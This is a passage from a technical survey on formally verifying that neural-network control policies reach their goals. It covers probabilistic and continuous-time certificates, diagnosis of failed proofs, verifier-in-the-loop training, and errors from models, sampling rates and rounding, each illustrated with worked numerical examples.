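Taking the logarithm turns a million into about 13.8, so the smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops from 200,000 to less than 3. In the walk, V(x) = 3^(x − 5) becomes the straight line L(x) = (x − 5) ln 3, which rises by about 1.1 per position. The left side of the last condition is L(x) + ln 0.6, or about L(x) − 0.51, so the condition holds with ε = 0.51 at every position.

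The last condition has to average exp(L), not L. For example, L(x) = (x − 5) ln 20 fails the condition because exp(L) more than doubles in expectation at each step. L falls by about 2.4 in expectation at each step, so a condition that averaged L would accept this function and give a success probability of 0.9999997, which is higher than the true value.

The logarithm also lets the check use a coarser grid. Moving a short distance from a grid point changes V by at most a certain percentage, so the allowance for error is small wherever V is small. A direct check of V has to assume V's steepest slope everywhere, even near the goal. In a numerical example by Badings and colleagues with p = 0.9999, the logarithmic check can use a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points in two dimensions.

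They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. For example, suppose a network has two hidden ReLUs that receive 4a − b and b − a, and it outputs the first plus twice the second. The usual method multiplies the greatest total effect of an input on the hidden layer, 4 + 1 = 5, by the largest output weight, 2, and gets a bound of 10. But input a mostly affects the first unit, whose output weight is only 1. Multiplying each effect by its own unit's output weight gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. A further refinement uses the fact that ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|, and reduces the bound to 4, the network's true constant.

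Badings and colleagues report that, with both improvements, they could consistently prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Their method also retrains the policy along with the certificate.

### Certificates in continuous time

A physical system changes continuously, so a proof for a model with discrete time steps does not automatically apply to it. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) compare a system whose state halves at each time step with one whose state decays continuously at a rate of one half. Without noise, the first shrinks to 50% of its initial value after one unit of time and the second to about 61%.

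They describe the system with a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW.

The first term is the drift, which is the movement without noise under the given policy. The second is the diffusion, in which W is a continuous random motion and g(x) sets its strength. Expected decrease over one step becomes a condition on the rate at which the expected value of V changes. For a single state variable, this rate is

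f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x),

where V′ is the slope of V and V″ its curvature. The second term appears because noise pushes the state up and down equally, but if V curves upwards, the rise on one side is greater than the fall on the other.

For f(x) = −x, g(x) = 1 and V(x) = x², the rate is −2x² + 1. V therefore falls on average only where x is more than about 0.71 from 0, whereas without noise it would fall everywhere except at 0. If the goal is [−1, 1], the rate is at most −1 outside it. If runs start in [−2, 2] and must avoid positions at distance 10 or more from 0, V is at most 4 at the start and at least 100 in the avoid set, so a run reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 4/100 = 96%.

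Neustroev and colleagues use the same formula, one minus the ratio of the highest initial value to the lowest value in the avoid set. They also give conditions under which the system stays in the goal after arriving, assuming that the noise vanishes at a resting point inside the goal. In the example above, the noise is equally strong everywhere, so every run will eventually leave [−1, 1] again.

#### Training until the bounds hold

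Neustroev and colleagues train V on sampled states and then check it on a grid of cells. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages. The method divides the state space into cells, bounds V and its expected rate of change over each whole cell, and uses the worst possible violations as the training penalty. If the penalty reaches zero, V satisfies the conditions everywhere and needs no separate check. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily. The network for V must use smooth units because the curvature of a ReLU is undefined at its corner.

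The two methods were compared on a pendulum with a trained controller and on geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process whose number of dimensions is easy to increase. All the proofs are for a probability of 95%, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| System | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
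| Brownian motion, 2 dimensions | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Brownian motion, 3 dimensions | out of memory | 640 s, 7,319 cells |
| Brownian motion, 4 dimensions | not run | 4,241 s, 61,228 cells |
| Brownian motion, 5 dimensions | not run | 114,282 s, 342,208 cells |

The new method used far fewer cells but took longer on the pendulum. Going from four to five dimensions increased the time from 71 minutes to almost 32 hours. The Brownian motion has a linear drift, so these results show how the method scales with dimension but not how it performs with a complicated policy in five dimensions.

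Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together. In the hardest case, a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables had to change from near-hover to forward flight. Proving that it would do so with 95% probability took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

### States outside the certificate's domain

In discrete time, a disturbance can carry the system past the avoid set or out of the region where V is defined. Žikelić and colleagues' conditions assume that this region is forward invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that such a region may be hard to find or may not exist. With normally distributed noise, for example, disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no bounded region is invariant.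 The remedy is to require V to be at least 1/(1 − p) outside the region as well, which counts leaving it as a failure.

An alternative is to use two functions, one that bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe states and another that decreases in expectation until the run reaches the goal. The first function also counts exits after arrival, so if every run eventually leaves the safe states, even long after reaching the goal, this method can't prove a positive probability of arrival.

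Cao and colleagues also examine a condition that avoids both problems. It uses a bounded function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 outside the safe states. At every safe state outside the goal, h must satisfy

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(next state)],

where λ is a fixed number slightly below 1. Applying this repeatedly shows that h(x₀) is at most the probability of success. A run that reaches the goal contributes at most 1 to the average, and a run that leaves the safe states first contributes at most 0. The contribution of a run that does neither shrinks to nothing, because each step multiplies it by λ again.

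A suitable h always exists for a single start whose true probability of success is greater than p. It is an open question whether one h always exists for a whole initial set. A reach-avoid supermartingale V also provides such a function, h = 1 − (1 − p)V. In the walk, this is 1 − 3^(x − 5)/243, which is 0.996 at the start and 0 at 10.

In the experiments, every problem was solved using the condition with λ, but some methods of finding h failed on some problems. For a predator-prey model, polynomial optimisation proved a probability of 90% in about five seconds, whereas ten rounds of training neural networks produced no proof. However, polynomial optimisation requires polynomial dynamics, and a ReLU network is not a polynomial.

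On a two-dimensional system from Žikelić and colleagues, the size of the certificate network mattered as much as the condition. With two layers of four units, the condition with λ proved an 80% probability of arrival and the reach-avoid supermartingale did not. With layers of eight units, both succeeded, in 33 and 31 seconds respectively. None of the four test systems used a neural network policy, so the comparison gives little evidence of how these conditions perform on learned controllers.

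### Reusing a certificate after a change

If water spills on part of a warehouse floor, a robot may move differently there, and the old certificate no longer applies. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to recover a weaker guarantee without any new training. Let m be the lowest value of the certificate in the region where the dynamics may have changed. If m is at least 1, the system still succeeds with probability at least

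min(p, 1 − 1/m).

This treats the whole changed region as part of the avoid set. The old proof already limits the probability of reaching any state where V is at least m, and nothing has changed outside the region. What happens inside the region doesn't matter, so there is no need to model the spill.

Suppose the odds in the walk change in some unknown way at positions 8 and above. With V(x) = 3^(x − 5), V is at least 27 there, so the proved probability drops from 0.996 to 1 − 1/27, or 0.963. If the change also affects position 6, where V is 3, the proved probability drops to 0.667. If the change affects position 4, where V is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee. Lutz and colleagues prove that the formula gives the highest probability the old certificate can guarantee for every possible change, because the system might get stuck as soon as it enters the changed region.

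In a warehouse example, a robot crosses from one room to the next with a proved probability of 0.88. After an obstacle makes a third room unsafe, the method lowers the proved probability to 0.70. For a neural certificate, the tool uses a lower bound on m, which keeps the result valid. In experiments, the method took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new proof, and in some cases its probabilities were competitive with those a new proof gave.

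The method is most useful for a robot with a separate policy for each part of its route. It shows which parts the change affects, so the robot may be able to take another route that uses only unaffected policies. When proofs with probabilities cover successive stages of a route, the probabilities multiply. If each of ten stages succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in which the previous stage may end, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

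### Proved probabilities and measured success rates

Simulating many runs also gives a probability, but only an estimate that depends on the sample. If an engineer simulates the walk 1,000 times from 5, there is a 98% chance that every run succeeds. The measured success rate is then 100%, although the true rate is slightly lower. From 1,000 successes, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99.7%. The certificate 8^(x − 5) proves 99.997% without relying on a sample. To support a rate of 99.9999% by simulation with the same confidence, the engineer would need about three million runs without a failure.

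A certificate's stated probability must hold for every start in the initial set, while simulations from random starts only estimate the average over that set. If a policy always fails from 0.01% of the starts, 1,000 random runs will miss all of them about 90% of the time. No valid certificate exists in that case, because the claim is false for those starts. Simulations also have to stop at some point, and a run that has not reached the goal by then may still reach it later.

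A certificate may, however, prove a probability much lower than the true one, as V(x) = x/5 does for the walk. In all four of Kong and colleagues' jointly trained systems, every simulated run succeeded, while the proofs guarantee a 95% probability of success. The target was 95%, so the gap doesn't show whether a higher probability could have been proved.

For systems with too many dimensions to divide into cells, Kong and colleagues instead check the conditions on V only at random states and adjust the last layer of its network until all the samples pass. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system and gave a success probability of 0.999994. That probability is valid only if the conditions hold on the whole state space, and the sampling shows, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, only that they hold on all but about 0.013% of it. If they fail on the rest, the system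 could get trapped there, and many runs might pass through that region even though it is small.

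## What to do when no proof is found

An attempt to prove that a policy reaches its goal can fail because the policy misses the goal, the approximation is too loose, the query is stricter than the task requires, or the solver runs out of time. Each cause needs a different remedy, and retraining a policy that already works wastes time and may break it. If the solver has returned a trajectory, one simulation is often enough to find the cause.

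### Replaying the counterexample

The engineer takes the first state of the solver's trajectory and runs the exact closed loop from there up to the deadline, even if the query concerned an earlier step. If the model includes disturbances, the replay must use the ones the solver chose, because the start alone doesn't determine the run. The diagnosis then has four cases:

1. The exact run is outside the goal at every step up to the deadline. The policy fails, and no better solver or tighter bound can change that.
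2. The exact run arrives, and the query concerned a single step. The trajectory refutes at most the claim that all runs are in the goal at that step. If the task only requires arrival by the deadline, the engineer should pose the joint query, which looks for one run that is outside the goal at every step.
3. The exact run arrives, but the query was already a joint one. The solver's trajectory exists only in the loosened model, so the approximation is too loose.
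4. The solver timed out. There is nothing to replay, and the engineer has learned nothing about the policy.

In the second case, the approximation may also be too loose. The engineer can check this by looking at the exact run at the step in the query. If the run is inside the goal at that step, the counterexample is spurious even for the single-step claim.

If the exact run misses the goal, the simulation is worth continuing past the deadline. A run that arrives two steps late may need only a later deadline. If a deterministic run returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, it will never arrive.

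Tools that compute reachable sets do not return a trajectory that fails, so the engineer has to look for one by simulating the system from sampled starting states. A very large reachable set is as uninformative as a timeout. In tests on a quadrotor model, Shen and Chou found that the tool immrax returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95% of cases, but these results came from numerical overflow and are not evidence against the controller.

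### A failed search that hides a working policy

Policy A, which lowers the position by 1 at every step, shows how the diagnosis works. Runs start in [2, 5], the goal is [0, 1] and the deadline is four steps. The search for a common step fails, as before, and replaying the solver's counterexamples gives:

| Step in the query | Start | Position at that step | Exact run first enters the goal at |
|---|---|---|---|
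| 1 | 5 | 4 | step 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | step 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | step 4 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | step 1 |

Every run reaches the goal when replayed. The solver's positions match the exact run, so the approximation did not cause the proof to fail, and tighter bounds would give the same four answers. This is the second case, and the joint query for four steps completes the proof.

The looser model, in which each step lowers the position by 0.9 to 1, gives an example of the third case. Its joint query for four steps returns a run from 5 that misses the goal, but the exact run from 5 reaches it. After one step, the solver's run is at 4.1 and the exact run is at 4, so the engineer can see which bound to tighten.

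Tightening the model doesn't fully solve the problem here. If the smallest step in the model is 0.99, the slowest run from 5 is still at 1.04 after four steps. Proving the claim for a start of 5 requires an exact model, because the true run from 5 lands exactly on the edge of the goal. The engineer could instead move the deadline to five steps or leave out the highest starts. With steps of at least 0.9, the four-step proof works for starts in [2, 4.6], and with steps of at least 0.99, it works for starts in [2, 4.96].

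### Remedies and their costs

| Finding | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact run arrives shortly after the deadline | Later deadline | Weaker claim and a longer query |
| Exact runs miss from a few starts | Proof for the other starts | The policy must not take over from the excluded starts |
| Exact runs miss from many starts | Retraining | The new policy needs new tests and a new proof |
| Exact run arrives, single-step query | Joint query | More alternatives for the solver, and runs may arrive at different steps |
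| Exact run arrives, joint query | Tighter bounds | More segments in every query |
| Enclosure grows at each new box | Longer symbolic runs between boxes | Each problem contains more copies of the network |
| Enclosure too wide for the goal | Smaller pieces of the initial set | The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables |
| Timeout | Shorter horizon, smaller pieces or a smaller network | The shorter claim may be false, and a smaller network needs retraining |

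If a twenty-step query times out, a ten-step query is worth trying because it has fewer copies of the network, and a proof of arrival within ten steps also proves arrival within twenty. A SAT answer for ten steps leaves the twenty-step question open. While the solver runs, the engineer can simulate random starts, since a single failing run would make the proof attempt pointless.

Shen and Chou measured how much longer it takes to compute tighter reachable sets. In one test, dividing the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

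Splitting helped less on a robot arm with ten joints. Without splitting, the enclosure of the arm's tip was 0.84 wide and 1.23 high after 100 steps. Splitting into 512 pieces reduced it to 0.74 by 0.90 but took seven times as long to compute. In 100,000 simulated runs, the tip stayed within a region of 0.48 by 0.63. If the goal were a square with sides of 0.7, the simulated runs could all fit inside it, but the proof would still fail.

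### Proving the claim for part of the initial set

If the policy fails from some initial states, or the verifier cannot prove that it succeeds from them, the engineer can still certify the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, divide the initial set into equal pieces, run the verifier on each one and certify those that pass. They then divide what is left into twice as many pieces as before, and repeat until the certified part stops growing.

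Suppose policy A may start anywhere in [2, 5.5], again with a deadline of four steps. Starts above 5 arrive too late. With a joint query for each piece, the procedure goes as follows:

| Round | Set to divide | Pieces | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 5.5] | 2 | [2, 3.75] |
| 2 | [3.75, 5.5] | 4 | [3.75, 4.625] |
| 3 | [4.625, 5.5] | 8 | [4.625, 4.953] |

After three rounds, the certified part covers more than 98% of the starting states from which the policy succeeds. The procedure doesn't show whether the policy fails from the remaining states or the proof only needs smaller pieces, so the engineer should replay a few of them. The system must also check that its state is in the certified part before it switches to the policy.

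Another policy can be trained for the remaining starts. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, save each controller that passes verification for some of the starts, then train another for the rest. They also lengthen the verified horizon gradually during training and record states that violated the requirement or came close. Their controllers had verified horizons up to ten times longer than those of earlier methods. These proofs show only that the system avoids unsafe states for a fixed number of steps. In their drone example, the reward encourages reaching the goal quickly, but the proof covers only safe flight for the first 50 steps. Dividing the starts in this way would also work for arrival if each controller were proved to reach the goal from its own share of them.

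### Why a safety filter does not supply progress

If the policy itself fails, a filter that replaces unsafe commands with safe ones can keep the system out of unsafe states. The filter can judge each command separately by checking that the next state is one from which the system can still stay safe. This check doesn't ensure that the system reaches its goal, because each step of waiting can pass even if the system waits forever.

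A filter can even cause such a failure. For example, there might be an obstacle at [2.4, 2.6] and a filter that cancels any command that would move the system into it. At 3.5, Policy A gives a command that would move the system to 2.5, inside the obstacle. The filter cancels the command, so the system stays at 3.5 and the policy gives the same command again. This repeats forever, so the system avoids the obstacle but never reaches the goal.

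Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, build the safety rule into training by projecting the network's weights instead of its commands. They divide the state space into cells. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so they also divide the possible slopes and offsets of its linear pieces into ranges. For each cell, they bound the next states that each range could produce and discard the ranges that may lead to an obstacle. They then train a small network for each cell and use a linear program to adjust its last layer, so that every linear piece falls within a safe range and the commands change little. After this projection, the network is safe even if it was trained badly.

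To guide the policy to the goal, Sun and Shoukry count the fewest moves from each cell to the goal, then choose for each cell the range of controllers that lets the largest part of it move to a cell with a lower count. This shows only that some controller in the range makes progress from each state in that part, and the trained network may be a different controller. Sun and Shoukry therefore say that reaching the goal depends on the training effort and the quality of the data, and that the finished networks still need verification.

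The theorem requires each cell's network to move the system from every state in that cell to a cell with a lower count. If this condition holds, the count is a certificate that falls by at least 1 at each step. If one cell fails the check, only that cell's network needs more training.

They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in two workspaces, one divided into 552 cells and the other into 904. Each network had four hidden units. Collecting the data and training the networks took about 14 minutes for the first workspace and 22 for the second. With ordinary networks trained on the same data, the robot collided with obstacles from some starts, even when the networks had three layers of 128 units. With the projected networks, it avoided all obstacles, as guaranteed, and reached the goal in every run shown, though these runs don't prove that it would do so from every start. A test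 with a small real car on a race track covered only obstacle avoidance.

The number of cells limits the method. In a test with simple linear systems, the number rose from 69 in two dimensions to 17,664 in ten, and the time to compute the transitions between cells rose from under a second to 2.7 hours.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

Another approach is to use the verifier's output as the training signal. Wang and colleagues did this in 2021 by scoring each version of the policy on its reachable set. One of their scores for the goal works like this:

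- if the reachable set does not touch the goal, the score is minus the square of the shortest distance between them;
- if they overlap, the score is the size of the overlap.

A similar score measures the distance from the avoid set. The verifier is a complicated program with no formula to differentiate, so they estimate the slope by trying two nearby policies. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, p for a small change and d for the score,

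slope ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

They move θ in the direction that improves the scores, compute new reachable sets and repeat.

Suppose the policy is u = −k, with k to be learned, and runs from [2, 2.5] have two steps to reach [0, 1]. With k = 0.4, the runs end in [1.2, 1.7], which is 0.2 from the goal, so the score is −0.04. Raising k to 0.45 gives a score of −0.01, and lowering it to 0.35 gives −0.09. The slope of the score is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, so training raises k.

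However, the score becomes positive too early. With k = 0.56, the runs end in [0.88, 1.38], which overlaps the goal, but only runs with starting points up to 2.12 reach it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap does not guarantee arrival, so they finish by searching for the part of the initial set they can certify. For this search to prove arrival, it must accept a piece of the initial set only if the piece's enclosure lies entirely inside the goal at some step.

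The second score is the Wasserstein distance between the final reachable set and the goal, which measures the effort of moving one onto the other as if both were piles of sand. This score continues to improve after the sets first overlap.

The experiments tested both scores on a cruise control system and on an oscillator with two state variables. The comparison methods were LQR, a classical way to design linear controllers, and DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method. The success rates come from 500 simulated runs per controller.

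| Task | Method | Updates | Safe | Reached goal | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | LQR | none | 73% | 27% | unsafe |
| Cruise control | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | unknown |
| Cruise control | Distance and overlap | 62 | 100% | 100% | proved |
| Cruise control | Wasserstein | 64 | 100% | 100% | proved |
| Oscillator | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | unknown |
| Oscillator | Distance and overlap | 65 | 100% | 100% | proved for 60% of the initial set |
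| Oscillator | Wasserstein | 55 | 100% | 100% | proved |

The "unknown" verdict for DDPG on cruise control is due to the verifier as well as the policy, because the enclosures grew too large after about ten steps. The number of updates is also a poor measure of speed, because the time per update varies. For the oscillator, 55 updates with the Wasserstein score took about 79 minutes, or about 86 seconds each. With tighter enclosures, each update took 115 seconds but only about 40 were needed, so the total time hardly changed.

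The policies were also tiny. The cruise controller had two parameters, and the oscillator's network had two hidden units. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for cruise control over 75 steps, the method failed. The car has to brake first and accelerate later, so the command must change sharply with the state, which made the enclosures very loose. Small changes to the parameters then no longer changed the reachable set, so training had no gradient to follow. They instead trained a network for the first six steps, to avoid a collision, and a linear controller for the next 50, to reach the goal.

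### Relaxed verification

The 2025 method of Chaudhury and colleagues replaces the two trial policies with an exact gradient. It computes the reachable sets with CROWN, whose linear bounds are formulas that training software can differentiate. One backward pass therefore shows how each weight in the network affects the boxes. The bounds are loose but fast, which is why they call the verification relaxed. Their loss combines several terms:

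- the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal;
- the overlap of the boxes with the goal, which should be large, and with the obstacles, which should be small;
- the volume of the boxes;
- where the system should stay near the goal, the change from one late box to the next.

Each round computes the boxes up to the horizon, evaluates the loss, updates the weights and checks whether the policy meets the requirement.

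The volume term rewards policies that are easy to verify. In one experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues trained one policy with a weight of 4 on this term and another with a weight of 0.05. The policies behaved almost identically in simulation, but the boxes were much tighter for the one with the higher weight. Fast bounds are then enough for a check that would otherwise need splitting or a slower verifier. The system could also repeat the check while running if its goal or obstacles changed.

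On the oscillator, their method trained a policy in 44.5 seconds, while their replication of the 2021 approach took 187.6 seconds. The difference was greater on a unicycle model with three state variables, which had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal within 24 steps. The policy trained with estimated slopes was sensitive to its starting state and performed poorly. A linear policy trained with CROWN avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes touched one of them, so the proof failed. A network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units reached the goal, and its boxes stayed clear of both obstacles.

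#### The final check

A low loss does not prove that the policy reaches its goal. For example, if the goal is [0, 1], the box [−1, 2] is centred on the goal and covers it, but some runs may end outside the goal. Chaudhury and colleagues note that penalties of this kind may produce a policy that doesn't meet the requirement. Proof requires a final check that uses the finished weights and shows that a whole box lies inside the goal.

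In their experiment on staying near the goal, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the system can never leave the earlier box. That box runs from 8.4 to 13.9 in the first coordinate, but the goal runs only from 11.5 to 12.5, so the result proves that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it ever enters it. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the boxes prove that the vehicle avoids the obstacles for 20 steps, but the evidence that it reaches the goal comes from sampled runs.

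#### What the policies lose in performance

A policy that is easy to verify could be slower or less accurate than one trained only for the task. Shen and Chou measured this for controllers that follow a planned path and for neural models of the dynamics. They added a penalty on the width of the reachable sets during training and lengthened the horizon gradually, because long horizons made early training unstable. Tracking and prediction were only slightly worse than with ordinary training over 1,000 random initial sets, and the reachable sets were much tighter. In planning, success rates were similar under small disturbances, but planning with the verified sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models when disturbances were large.

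Wu and colleagues also report longer verified horizons without a significant loss of reward. The success rates of Wang and colleagues are a weaker test of whether performance is preserved, because they count any run that reaches the goal within the horizon, no matter how late it arrives or how much fuel it uses. An engineer who retrains a policy to obtain a proof should therefore compare arrival times and control effort before and after retraining.

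## What a goal-reaching proof covers in practice

A finished proof covers one network, one set of equations and one set of starting states. It applies to a real vehicle only if the equations and timing match the vehicle, the solver's arithmetic is reliable, and the policy receives the inputs that the proof assumes. The solver checks none of these conditions, so anyone who relies on the proof has to find out whether they hold. They should also read the formula to see how it defines "reaches the goal", which can mean several things.

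### Errors in the model

A loaded van that brakes more slowly than its model may miss a goal that the model reaches in every run. Some benchmark models don't describe any real vehicle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an airplane benchmark in which the aircraft's mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1. The model also treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the forces the controller commands.

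Engineers often fit a model to recorded motion instead of deriving it. A low average error on test data is not enough for a proof, because the largest error may occur in a state that nobody recorded. Without a bound on that error, a proof for the fitted model supports no claim about the real system.

With a bound, the engineer can work out how far the real system may drift from the model. Let e be the largest error the model can make in one step. Let L be a limit on how much one step of the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states. After T steps, the real state is at most

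e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

away from the modelled one. For e = 0.001 and T = 50, this distance is 0.05 if L is 1, but about 1.16 if L is 1.1, which is more than the width of the goal [0, 1]. The proof carries over to the real system if every modelled run arrives at least this far inside the goal. Alternatively, the engineer can include the error in the model as a disturbance, which is how the looser version of policy A works.

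What a proof covers depends on the type of disturbance as well as its size. In the competition's Unicycle benchmark, an error of up to 0.0001 affects the car's acceleration. The JuliaReach tool's team treated this error as an unknown constant, so their proof covers a steady error but not one that varies during the run.

It matters where the error bound comes from and whether it holds for every state and command that can occur in the proof. If the physics change later, the engineer needs a new proof, although a probabilistic certificate may still give a weaker guarantee.

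### Delays and the time between samples

The equation x' = f(x, c(x)) assumes that the network computes its command instantly. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use a more realistic model in which the controller measures the state at the start of one period and its command takes effect at the start of the next.

A delay of this kind would invalidate the proof for policy B, the two-unit network. Without the delay, every run comes to rest at 0, inside the goal. Suppose instead that each command is based on the previous position and that the first command is −1. Every run then passes through the goal and comes to rest at −1. The run from 2, for example, goes to 1, 0 and −1, and stays there.

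#### What happens between samples

A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants. Suppose policy A starts in [2.7, 3.3] and there is an obstacle at [2.4, 2.6]. After one step all positions are in [1.7, 2.3], and every run reaches the goal within three steps with no sample inside the obstacle. The discrete-time reach-avoid claim is true, but a vehicle moving continuously along the line would hit the obstacle every time.

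Clavière and colleagues studied ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance controller for drones whose networks choose a turn once per second. The two aircraft in their study fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet of each other. If they meet head-on, they close 1,300 feet between samples, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone between two samples, and a check made only at the samples would miss the collision.

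To prevent this, Clavière and colleagues compute two boxes for each period. The first contains every state the system can occupy during the period, and they check it for collisions. The second, tighter box covers only the states at the end of the period, and the next computation starts from it.

The method checks for arrival only at the sampling instants and stops following a box once it lies entirely inside the target set at one of them. The paper notes that this is very likely to miss the true moment of arrival but works well when the target behaves like an attractor, meaning that a system that enters it tends to stay. If the system passes through the target quickly, the method may never register the arrival and will keep following the run. A missed arrival can make a proof fail but can't make a false claim look true, whereas a collision missed between samples can make an unsafe system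 look safe.

#### Changing the time step or the control rate

The discrete-time equations are usually an approximation too. Euler's method, a common choice, assumes the rate of change stays constant throughout each step. In the TORA benchmark, a spring pulls a cart back and forth without friction. Without the rotating weight, the cart's swings would stay the same size. In the Euler version that Sidrane and colleagues verified, with steps of 0.1, the swings would grow by about 8% over the 15 steps. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a continuous system and its discrete version are fundamentally different and not directly comparable.

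Changing how often a network acts changes the closed loop, so the same equations and network can meet a requirement at one update rate and fail it at another. In the competition's single pendulum task, the angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run under that assumption in which the angle enters the required range too late.

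Faster control can also make a proof harder. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) analysed a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

| Control rate | Cells with a proof |
|---|---|
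| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

Every step adds some approximation error, and a higher rate means more steps per second, so the drop to 0% doesn't mean that the aircraft leaves the runway at 100 Hz.

For continuous control, the researchers replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. The result is a proof only if the margin covers the network's output everywhere in the cell. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers could neither confirm nor refute this. In a few others, the output exceeded the margin by around 5%. With margins 10% wider, the share of cells counted as reaching the goal fell only to 83%, but most checks were still inconclusive. The figure for continuous control is therefore proved only if the margins are wide enough, which has not been shown for most cells.

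Someone judging a proof needs to know the control period, the delay before a command takes effect, and whether the proof covers the states between samples. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that the control rate of real systems fluctuates slightly, which neither a fixed-rate nor a continuous model captures.

### Rounding and solver tolerance

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. In this arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If the goal contains only positions below 1, the computed run reaches it, even though the exact run ends at 1, outside the goal.

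Optimisation solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, often around one millionth. This may produce a spurious counterexample, which the engineer can detect by replaying it. A wrong UNSAT result is more serious because there is no trajectory to replay. It can occur if rounding makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real failing run.

OVERT guards against numerical errors in two ways. It leaves a small gap between each piecewise-linear bound and its curve, and it builds boxes from the solver's guaranteed bounds. When the solver minimises a coordinate, the guaranteed bound is called the dual bound, and the lowest value found so far is the primal value. Suppose the true minimum is 1, the primal value is 1.02 and the dual bound is 0.99. A box that started at 1.02 would leave out reachable states, so OVERT uses 0.99. According to Sidrane and colleagues,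 the primal value and dual bound are usually close, so using the dual bound makes the boxes only slightly larger.

The paper describes using dual bounds only for reachable sets. A feasibility query has no coordinate to bound, so the proof depends on the solver correctly reporting that no solution exists. One precaution is to prove that the policy reaches a slightly smaller goal, such as [0.001, 0.999] instead of [0, 1]. Errors much smaller than 0.001 then can't make a run that misses [0, 1] look like a success.

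Counterexamples need checking too, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. When a random simulation in the tool CORA violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis.

The network on the vehicle may use less precise numbers than the one in the proof. Suppose engineers compress policy B to save memory, and the second unit's output weight changes from 1 to 1.02. The run from 5 then goes to 4.08, 3.14, 2.18 and 1.21, so it misses the four-step deadline. Unless the proof covers the exact weights and number format that the vehicle uses, the engineer needs a bound on the difference between the two networks.

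### Policies that see images

Most of the proofs in earlier sections assume the policy receives the true state, but a real policy relies on sensors. If policy B's position sensor reads 0.2 too high, the system comes to rest at −0.2, outside the goal. An engineer can model a bounded sensor error like this as a disturbance. Describing every image that a camera might send the policy in a given state is much harder.

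Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The policy receives an 8-by-16-pixel image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce the image that the camera would see from a given position and heading. They used a generative adversarial network, in which the generator learns to produce images that another network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. The generator has two additional inputs, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash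 is visible. For verification, they replaced the generator with a simpler ReLU network trained to copy it.

Connecting the image generator to the control policy gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can bound the steering command for each cell of positions and headings over all values of the latent variables. The aircraft starts up to 10 metres from the centre line, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the computed reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre and stays there. The proof therefore covers both reaching that region and remaining in it, but only for images that the generator can produce.

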